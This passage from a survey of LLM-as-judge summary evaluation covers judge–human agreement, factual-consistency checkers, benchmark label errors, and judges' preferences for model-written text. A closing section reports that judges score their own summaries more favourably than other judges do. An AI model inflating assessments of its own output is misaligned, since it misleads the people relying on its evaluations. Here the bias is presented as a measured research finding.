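The judges in *LLM-ReSum* had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were well behind the best models of 2026. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested five much stronger judges on 1,820 sources, including Chinese novels, EU laws in 24 languages, scientific papers and collections of news articles. For each source, the judges scored and ranked six summaries, one written by a human and five by LLMs. The table gives the summary-level Kendall correlation with the human ranking on each dimension.

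| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

These values are high for comparisons of individual summaries, and they show no general weakness on content. On average, the judges agreed with people most about informativeness and least about conciseness. No model was the best judge on every dimension.

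The judges agreed less well with people on single pairs of summaries, matching them on 71.5 to 84.2% of pairs. For coherence, Kimi matched the majority of raters on 71.5% of pairs, although its correlation of 0.73 would imply about 86% if there were no ties. Part of this gap may arise because the correlations use the raters' average scores, while the percentages use their majority preferences. A third of the pairs include the human-written summary, which both people and judges usually preferred, so those pairs were comparatively easy.

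Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues calculated agreement across all the datasets combined, so the results don't show whether these judges do worse on longer documents. They also divided the scientific papers into three groups by length. The judges rated human-written summaries as more informative than LLM summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 points for the longest. LLMs may write worse summaries of long papers, or the judges may miss more of what those summaries get right. Telling which would require human ratings of the same three groups.

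*CourtPressGER* (2025), a German study, found close agreement between an LLM judge and human rankings on long legal texts, but only for whole systems. It compared ten system set-ups that turned court rulings into press releases. The Kendall correlation had an absolute value of 0.82, meaning the judge and the human ranking agreed on 41 of 45 pairs of set-ups. About 99% of the rulings fit within 32,000 tokens. The human evaluation was small, however.

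### Patents and medical texts

The highest correlations in *LLM-ReSum* are for patents, where two panels had a correlation of 1.00 with human ratings of factual consistency. The dataset contains summaries by six systems, but the correlations appear to rest on only five. Many of them match those in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 30 patents by some of the same researchers, which reports human scores for five systems. The table gives that study's average accuracy scores.

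| System | People (1 to 5) | GPT-4 (1 to 5) | SummaC (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.35 | 3.90 | 0.76 |
| XLNet | 2.88 | 2.90 | 0.93 |
| BART | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.94 |
| LongT5 | 2.08 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| T5 trained on patents | 2.02 | 2.20 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 ordered nine of the ten pairs of systems as people did. It reversed only LongT5 and the patent version of T5, whose human scores differed by 0.06 points. This lowers the Kendall correlation from 1.00 to 0.80, which isn't statistically significant with five systems. Four of the ten pairs were also easy to order because GPT-3.5 was so far ahead.

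SummaC, the best metric on arXiv papers, had a correlation of zero on patents. Three of the systems mostly copied text from the patents, and SummaC gave them its highest scores because a source always supports sentences copied from it. The patent version of T5 joined copied fragments without making them coherent, and people gave it the lowest accuracy score.

ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy ratings, so the panels with perfect correlation ordered only one more pair of systems correctly. There were no reference summaries, so ROUGE measured overlap with the patents themselves. Exact wording matters in patents, as it does in prescriptions, because a near-synonym can change what a claim covers. But five systems are too few to show that ROUGE or an LLM judge can be trusted on patents in general.

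In medicine, the main difficulty is that experts disagree with each other. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 Turbo read each pair in both orders, and a summary won only if it was chosen both times.

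GPT-4 Turbo's verdict matched at least one expert in 83% of cases. All the experts agreed in only 19% of cases, and groups of three agreed in 54%. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree this often. If they can choose either summary or a tie, at least two of the three possible verdicts count as correct whenever they disagree. A judge that picked verdicts at random would then match an expert in at least 60% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo clearly did better than that, but this doesn't mean it was right 83% of the time.

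### Judges that mix up the dimensions

In their 2023 tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Shen and colleagues found that agreement with people also varied with the system that wrote the summaries. They correlated ChatGPT's scores with the experts' scores separately for each of 12 SummEval systems, and the correlations for factual consistency differed by up to 0.5. A judge that agrees with people on one system's summaries may therefore agree with them much less on another's.

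Part of this variation reflects ChatGPT's lower agreement with people on better systems. Shen and colleagues measured this with a "meta-correlation" between a system's average human score and the judge's agreement with people on that system's summaries. The value is near zero if the judge is equally reliable for all systems and negative if it agrees less with people on better ones. For factual consistency, the Kendall meta-correlation was −0.64 for ChatGPT and −0.24 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's was −0.85 for relevance. ROUGE had no significant negative values, although its overall agreement with people was lower.

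ChatGPT also marked summaries down on one dimension for faults that belonged to another. When it had to give a reason before its score, it sometimes lowered factual consistency because a summary repeated itself, or fluency because important details were missing. SummEval's crowd workers had made similar mistakes. ChatGPT's average scores were well below the experts' on every dimension, probably in part because it penalised the same fault several times.

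In a second prompt, Shen and colleagues replaced the open-ended reasons with a multiple-choice question in which each answer described one score. ChatGPT's scores rose and came closer to the experts' on every dimension except relevance, but the prompt didn't improve agreement overall.

For factual consistency, ChatGPT agreed better with people on the systems where its scores from the two prompts also agreed with each other. A team could therefore compare the two sets of scores to find ones that may be unreliable, without collecting new human ratings. The check did not work for relevance, and Shen and colleagues tested it on only 12 systems.

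These old tests are still a reason to read a judge's explanations, because a factual consistency score is misleading if the explanation for it is about repetition.

### What people and judges find hard

Two groups of raters can agree about which summaries are good but differ on which are hard to score. Cong and colleagues tested this with their Rasch estimates for SummEval. The quality estimates from all 17 LLM judges and those from all eight human raters had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, well below the 0.69 between the larger judges and the experts.

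The Rasch model also predicts the score that each rater should give. Cong and colleagues defined the "residual hardness" of a summary on one dimension as the average distance between these predictions and the actual scores:

Hardness = (1/R) × the sum, over all R raters, of |actual score − expected score|

If the model expects three raters to give a summary 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0, and they give it 5, 3 and 4, the differences are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The summary's hardness is their average, 0.53. Even a bad summary has a hardness close to zero if every rater gives it about the low score that the model expects.

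Each of the 1,600 summaries has a hardness value for each of four dimensions, giving 6,400 cases. The correlation between human and LLM hardness was only 0.09. It was also 0.09 between the larger judges and the experts, although these two groups agreed much better on quality. Good agreement on quality therefore gives almost no information about which of an LLM judge's scores are unreliable.

The differences were largest for two dimensions. In the table, a case is hard for a group if its hardness is above that group's median over all cases.

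| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Factual consistency was harder for LLM judges, perhaps because they have to check each claim against the source, while coherence was harder for people, who may have different ideas of what a well-organised summary looks like. The kind of summary mattered less. Summaries made of sentences copied from the source were hard for judges in 51.8% of cases and for people in 38.9%.

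A high hardness value can also come from the Rasch model, which gives each summary a single quality for all four dimensions. The summary with "camera camera camera" has high factual consistency but low fluency, and a single quality can't predict both, so this summary will seem hard even though its fault is obvious. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness may reflect poor model fit as well as real disagreement between raters. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how difficult each dimension is to judge.

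The most useful cases to identify in advance are those that people find easy and LLM judges find hard, because a short human check could correct them. They made up 1,494 of the 6,400 cases (23%). Cong and colleagues tried to predict them with logistic regression, using the words and lengths of the source and summary, the numbers of sentences, digits and negations in the summary, and whether the summary was copied from the source.

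The classifier did only modestly better than chance. Given one case of this kind and one other, it ranked the right one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Relevance was the easiest dimension to predict, at 72%, and coherence the hardest, at 62%. For relevance, summaries that were very short compared with their source were more likely to be easy for people and hard for judges. For factual consistency, the most influential features included the number of digits, sentences and negations, which fits the idea that judges have trouble checking details.

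The classifier did worse on articles it hadn't seen in training. Its average precision (roughly, the share of flagged cases of the right kind) fell from 0.34 to 0.29, while guessing would give 0.23. Cong and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter definition that counted only the easiest quarter of cases for people and the hardest quarter for judges. The classifier then ranked the right case higher 68% of the time overall, but only 58% for coherence.

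## Factual errors: what checkers, judges and people each catch

In SummEval, factual consistency was the hardest quality dimension for LLM judges. Factual errors also remain common. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a summarisation leaderboard, run by the software company Vectara, that tracks hallucinations, or statements that the source doesn't support. In October 2026, hallucination rates for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. An automated checker produced these rates, so they include its mistakes.

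### Comparing sentences

SummaC, which beat LLM judges on long scientific papers, uses an entailment model. Such models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and work badly on whole documents. In one example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model gave a 0.91 probability that an article entailed its summary, although the article supported only two of the summary's three sentences.

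SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. The table gives the entailment probabilities for the same example.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
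| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simplest version averages the highest value in each column, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985. Averaging makes errors harder to spot in longer summaries. If nine sentences had a value of 0.98 and one had 0.04, the score would be 0.89. Checking the lowest value as well makes such errors easier to find.

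Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The simple version reached 72.1% on six datasets, and a version that learns from all the values in each column reached 74.4%. Both can fail when a summary sentence combines facts from several source sentences, because no single source sentence supports all of it.

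### Asking questions

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. One model writes questions about the names and noun phrases in the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the average word overlap (F1) between the paired answers.

One of their examples is a summary of a rugby match.

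| Question | Answer from summary | Answer from source |
|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches |

With only these questions, the score would be (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33. The source describes a six-match unbeaten run, which could include draws, so matching answers don't prove that the question itself is accurate. QAGS normally uses 20 questions. With ten, its correlation with human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 0.55 to 0.41.

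QuestEval, by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, adds questions written from the source, to test whether the summary includes the important content.

Precision = the average, over questions from the summary, of the F1 between the two answers

Recall = the sum of W(q) × P(the summary answers q) / the sum of W(q), over questions q from the source

W(q) is the estimated importance of a question. QuestEval's final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On SummEval, precision alone correlated at 0.47 with factual consistency and 0.22 with relevance, recall alone at 0.31 and 0.38, and the combined score at 0.42 and 0.39. Adding recall therefore weakens QuestEval as a check for factual errors. Recall counts wrong answers as well as right ones, because it measures only whether the summary contains an answer.

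### Checking claim by claim

Many current checkers split a summary into short claims and compare each one with the source. The table applies this method to the two Townsend candidates from the first section.

| Candidate | Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paul Merson came on as a substitute | No, it was Townsend |
| A | The substitution came with seven minutes left | Yes |
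| A | The match was against Burnley | Yes |
| B | Townsend came off the bench | Yes |
| B | He came on late | Yes |
| B | The match was against Burnley | Yes |

Candidate A scores 2/3 and candidate B scores 3/3, the reverse of their ROUGE order. But A's score depends on how the software splits the sentence into claims. If every claim names the player ("Merson came on with seven minutes left", "Merson came on against Burnley"), all three are false and A scores 0. A rule that rejects any summary with an unsupported claim rejects A however the sentence is split. Candidate B passes only if the checker accepts "came off the bench" and "late" as paraphrases of the article.

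A checker's verdict also doesn't identify which part of a rejected claim is wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary in which police order Amazon to stop operating. In the source, the company is Philips and the police let it continue. A checker would return the same "unsupported" verdict if only the company's name were wrong.

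Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked LLMs to describe each error in words. They tested Llama-3-405B, GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-Sonnet on FINAL, a benchmark of 1,405 summaries. The best result was an F1 of 0.67, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The models often reported omissions as errors, although they were told to check only what the summary contained. Asking first whether a summary had any errors made the results worse, because the models then passed too many summaries that contained errors.

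### Why copying makes word overlap look like truth

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues collected human ratings of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 239 XSum summaries. Three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each summary sentence, and a summary's score was the share of its sentences that the majority judged supported. The table gives the Spearman correlations with these scores that Liu, Iter and colleagues reported in 2023.

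| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.324 | −0.011 |
| BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.008 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 |

On XSum, ROUGE-L scores gave no information about factual consistency, while G-Eval scores correlated moderately with it. The gap was smaller on CNN/DailyMail, where BARTScore did almost as well as G-Eval.

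Word overlap with a reference summary correlates with factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum, probably because CNN/DailyMail summaries copy much more of the article. The CNN/DailyMail references also stay close to the article's wording, so a summary that shares many words with its reference has probably copied much of the article, and copied sentences are usually correct. Word overlap can therefore correlate with factual consistency without measuring it. On XSum, systems rephrase the article, so correct and incorrect summaries both contain new wording.

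Summaries made of passages copied from the source can still mislead readers. Zhang, Wan and Bansal found at least one problem in 30.3% of their 1,600 summaries of this type. In one, a system placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Readers would conclude that the climbers died while cleaning Mount Everest, but according to the article they died trying to reach the summit. Only about 5% of the summaries had a wrong connection or reference of this kind. Most of the others with problems were ambiguous, for example because they left out the noun that a pronoun referred to.

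The two systems that selected passages to maximise ROUGE had the most problems, and copying the article's first three sentences caused the fewest. A checker that tests each sentence separately will miss these problems, because the source supports each sentence on its own.

### Current checkers on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact is now the main public test for these checkers. It contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human label. Four datasets consist of summaries of news, interviews or meetings, and most of the others contain answers to questions. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the 11 datasets. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. In the CNN/DailyMail part, for example, 501 of 558 summaries are labelled "supported", so a checker that accepts everything would be right 90% of the time.

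The next table combines the scores from Hobbs and Hinson for November 2026 with those from *HalluGuard* (2025) for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. The last column is the mean score across the four summary datasets.

| System | All 11 datasets | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Four summary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
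| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 |

The best overall score is less than two points above Qwen3-32B's. On the summary datasets, Qwen3-32B does as well as Clef and better than Decider. Differences of one point mean little. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives Jev a score of 78.6 with an interval from 77.6 to 79.6, and most of the systems in the table score within that interval.

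Nimble, Clef, Decider and Jev are decision models, which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines two decision models with a general-purpose LLM. It splits claims into parts and counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

GauntletScore's largest lead is on CNN/DailyMail, where checking summaries one sentence at a time helped it find single wrong details, but it still caught only 33 of 57 unsupported summaries. One of its decision models used alone caught 21. On XSum, GauntletScore rejected 35% of the supported summaries, compared with 23% for the decision model. XSum summaries paraphrase heavily, so a strict checker rejects more correct ones.

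Two checkers can have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with its component models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
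| General-purpose LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The general-purpose LLM caught the most errors, and its balanced accuracy did not differ significantly from GauntletScore's. A team checking medical summaries might choose the LLM despite its extra false alarms. One of the decision models could be better if an expert has to investigate every alarm and errors are less harmful.

Results also depend on the benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84% for o3-mini-high on FaithBench, another set of summaries with human labels. This score can't be compared directly with those of the systems above, because the summaries and labels are different.

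### What a judge needs to see

A judge can't check whether a source supports a claim without seeing the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three LLM judges on the same 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with and without the source. The balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Providing the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash.

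They also tested Gemini Flash on 632 sentences from FRANK, a set of news summaries with human labels.

| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged most sentences, whether or not they contained errors. Giving it the article improved its accuracy by reducing false alarms, although it also found slightly fewer errors. Adding a reference undid 82% of the gain in precision, the share of flagged sentences that were actually wrong. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even when the article supported them. The result held in three runs, but with only one judge and one dataset. In a test using questions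 with a single correct answer, adding that answer as a reference improved the judge's accuracy.

A judge may not need the whole source to find most errors. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini Flash on 166 answers to questions, giving it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for each reported error reduced false alarms to 2.88. Judging summaries may require more context, because they often combine facts from several places.

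An LLM judge can't always make use of the source, even when it is provided. On longer documents from HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, providing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues also tested an entailment model whose results they assembled into a graph of claims and evidence. On RAGTruth, a set of LLM responses based on supplied texts, it found as many errors as the LLM judge with a quarter fewer false alarms. But on HaluEval summaries, it flagged 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

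### Errors that people miss

All these scores are calculated as if human labels were correct, but people also miss factual errors. Li, Wu and colleagues tested SummEval's crowd workers and GPT-4 against SummEval's expert ratings in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*. They counted a summary as bad if the experts rated its factual consistency 3 or less, and 9.6% of summaries were bad by this measure. The crowd workers found 17% of the bad summaries, and only 8% of the summaries they flagged were bad, which is no better than flagging at random. GPT-4 found 71% of the bad summaries, and 65% of the summaries it flagged were bad.

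People may also judge a whole summary by its overall impression, and they seem to accept many that are mostly right, even though most benchmarks define a summary as consistent only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight LLMs judge each sentence separately, then compared human labels for whole summaries with both the average and the lowest sentence score. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest score for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for only three of the five.

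Zhang, Feng and Zhou then examined summaries that people had labelled consistent but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the summaries labelled consistent in LLM-AggreFact, excluding CNN/DailyMail and single-sentence summaries. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them from each benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. A checker loses points on the leaderboard for correctly flagging these sentences, so even a perfect checker may score well below 100%.

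Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the same problem when they rechecked an older dataset for FINAL. They had an LLM suggest possible errors and then decided themselves which were real. Of 500 summaries labeled "consistent", 128 contained errors, and the total number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old labels, if a judge had flagged all 128 summaries, they would have been counted as 128 false alarms. The new labels may still be incomplete, because they leave out any errors that both the original annotators and the LLM missed.

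Reviewers don't always agree either. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers to medical questions, which contain errors similar to those in summaries. They sent 834 passages for review, nearly all because annotators disagreed with each other or with a GPT-5 judge. Compared with medical experts' decisions, GPT-5 missed an error in 21% of these passages and raised a false alarm in 7%. Two experts reviewing the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers 33%.

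People also disagree about where an error is. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, the F1 overlap between the passages marked as wrong was at most 0.34 for two human annotators and at most 0.20 for a human annotator and the LLM Gemma 3.

### Supported by the source, or true?

Some apparent disagreements arise because raters answer different questions. Cecil and Freedman's reviewers judged whether medical statements were true, not whether a source supported them. A statement can be true without the source supporting it, and vice versa.

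In a short source text adapted from an example by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, leave on Apollo 11 on July 16, 1969 and land on the Moon four days later. The text mentions no other crew member.

| Statement in the summary | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong was 38 | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Collins stayed in orbit | No | Yes |
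| Both men were 39 | No | No |

The statement about Collins is correct, but the writer must have added it from general knowledge. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would accept it, while a rater who follows SummEval's definition would mark it as an error. Laban and colleagues call such a summary "accurate but inconsistent". A summary can also be consistent but false, for example if it repeats a wrong launch date from the source.

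LLM judges often confuse whether a statement is true with whether the source supports it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models tended to accept true statements that were missing from the source, apparently because the statements matched what the models had learned in training. In FaithBench, annotators labelled some unsupported additions "benign", and the judges in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* usually classified summaries with such additions as consistent.

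The problem also affects human ratings. Wang and colleagues found that unsupported details in XSum references, such as first names, made errors hard for both people and QAGS to recognise. They therefore put the reference back at the start of the article before collecting ratings. Without this step, a rater who knew a politician's first name might have accepted it in a summary, while a stricter rater would have marked it as unsupported.

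*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses one test for answers based on a supplied document and others for answers from memory or web search. Its overall score averages the test results, so a model that scores well overall may still add unsupported facts to summaries. A team that needs summaries to be both supported and true has to check each claim against both the source and independent evidence.

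## Preferences of LLM judges that people do not share

Averaging an LLM judge's scores over many summaries mostly cancels out its random errors, but not its consistent preferences. If a judge rates longer or model-written summaries higher than people do, scoring more documents only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### GPT-4 and the freelancers' summaries

Liu, Iter and colleagues tested whether G-Eval favours text written by language models. They used summaries that Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had collected because the references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum were poor. Six freelance writers summarised news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter, and GPT-3.5 summarised the same articles at the same length. Six raters then compared 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary. Overall, they liked the two kinds equally.

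Liu, Iter and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether people preferred the freelancer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated the two as tied. GPT-4 gave the freelancers' summaries higher scores when people preferred them, so its scores partly reflected people's preferences. But it gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average in all three groups, even where people preferred the freelancers'. The differences were small, with all six averages between 3.75 and 4.

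The researchers suggest two explanations. Good summaries are hard to tell apart, and the raters' agreement on overall preference was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). A language model may also judge summaries by the same criteria it uses to write them.

Low agreement can explain why GPT-3.5 led in all three groups. If the human verdicts were mostly noise, the groups would contain much the same mix of summaries, so any lead would appear in all of them. But noise doesn't explain the lead itself, since people were evenly divided.

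Writing style may be part of the reason. About 92% of the words in GPT-3.5's summaries came from the article, compared with 81% in the summaries by freelancers, who never copied a whole sentence. Some of the lead may also reflect better quality. In separate ratings by crowd workers, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the freelancers on factual consistency (0.98 against 0.93 out of 1) and relevance (4.40 against 4.26 out of 5), but lower on coherence (4.26 against 4.39).

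The raters' tastes also varied. One rater had written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words, yet preferred GPT-3.5's summaries, which copied more heavily, 57% of the time. The raters agreed more on the narrower question of which summary contained more facts, with an alpha of 0.32.

### Small judges and overlap with the human summary

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger preference for model-written text. Nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters made more than 94,000 judgments between human and model-written summaries of 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only articles with a human summary of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times.

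The researchers measured how similar each model-written summary was to the human one by averaging two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. Ordinary summaries never scored above 0.55, so the researchers also had two models rephrase human summaries while keeping long phrases intact.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, chose the model-written summary more often as overlap fell. When the two summaries were similar, the judges more often chose based on the order in which they appeared. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the model-written summary less than 25% of the time when overlap was above 0.5. The preference for model-written summaries extended even to those written by Gemma 3 1B.

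Fang and colleagues collected no human preferences, so their results can't show that the judges were wrong. A judge has little reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries, so any preference, justified or not, will be clearest when the summaries differ most. People, too, might have preferred many of the model-written summaries to the CNN/DailyMail references.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) provides direct evidence that people dislike these references. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the references an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23, or 5.68 after a correction for their greater length. In 20 of 143 comparisons, people rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the references. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article.

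Fang and colleagues show that small judges almost never prefer these human summaries. A team that uses such a judge to claim that its system writes better than people therefore needs human raters to confirm the result.

### Why frontier judges preferred human summaries

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the opposite preference in 2026. Human-written summaries won 66 to 90% of comparisons with each of five current models when people ranked them, and 70 to 95% when the models ranked them. The study excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries.

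The judges' higher percentages may not mean that they preferred human summaries more strongly than people did. The researchers calculated a win rate from each person's ranking and then averaged the rates, but they averaged the judges' rankings before counting wins, which makes a majority look larger. If three independent judges each prefer the human summary 70% of the time, a majority will prefer it 78% of the time. The judges also ranked summaries of 11,499 sources, while people ranked summaries of only 1,820.

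The three studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Liu, Iter and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | GPT-4 | Nine small models | Five frontier models |
| Human summaries | By freelancers | Dataset references | Dataset references, plus 120 new summaries |
| Sources | Short news articles | News and WikiSum articles | Novels, laws, science and grouped news |
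| Judge's task | Score each summary | Name the better summary | Score four dimensions and rank six summaries |
| People preferred | Neither | Not measured | Human summaries |
| Judges preferred | GPT-3.5 summaries | Model-written summaries | Human summaries |

The quality of the human summaries probably matters a lot. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used references that include official summaries of EU laws and synopses by human editors. They also had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries without AI tools, taking up to two hours for each. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, with the informativeness lead for scientific papers rising from 0.34 to 0.43 points. The freelancers in the earlier study needed only about 12 to 15 minutes per article, but their articles were much shorter and easier to summarise.

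Rating several dimensions separately may also favour human summaries. The frontier judges scored them 0.24 to 0.47 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and 0.34 to 0.53 points higher for faithfulness. The differences in coherence and conciseness were small and sometimes favoured the models. Fang and colleagues asked for the best summary without giving criteria, so their judges may have given more weight to polish. But the people in the 2026 study also ranked the summaries by overall quality, and they still preferred the human ones. An overall verdict therefore doesn't always favour models, at least when raters have scored the separate dimensions first.

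The effect of judge strength is harder to assess because the small and frontier judges never compared the same pairs. Among the small judges, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had much the same preference as the smaller Mistral. GPT-4, among the strongest models in 2023, also scored model-written summaries higher.

The selection of human raters may explain part of the difference between the two human results. For the 2026 study, the researchers accepted only applicants whose scores correlated at 0.65 or higher with an expert's on every dimension, and they excluded raters who later disagreed too much with the others. This produced alphas of 0.70 or more, but it may also have selected people who share the experts' taste. Selection is less likely to explain the whole result, because the frontier judges were not selected this way and still preferred the human summaries.

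### When a judge scores its own summaries

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also calculated the results including each judge's scores for its own summaries. The table shows the human summaries' average score minus each model's, so a negative number means the model's summaries scored higher.

| Model | Faithfulness, self-scores excluded | Included | Coherence, self-scores excluded | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
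| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Each model did better when its own scores were included, though the effect on the average looks modest because only one of the five judges was scoring itself. Including GPT-5.4's own scores moved its coherence gap by 0.15 points, so GPT-5.4 must have rated its own coherence about 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 points more favourably than the other judges did. The same calculation gives 1.15 points for Claude's faithfulness, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5.

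Excluding self-scores can't explain why these judges preferred human summaries, because human summaries still led in informativeness and faithfulness when self-scores were included. Self-scoring also can't explain most of what Fang and colleagues found, because only one in nine of their judge-writer pairs matched a model with itself.

Earlier studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own news summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared each model's scores for its own summaries with other judges' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries too high, but Llama 3.1 70B rated its own too low.

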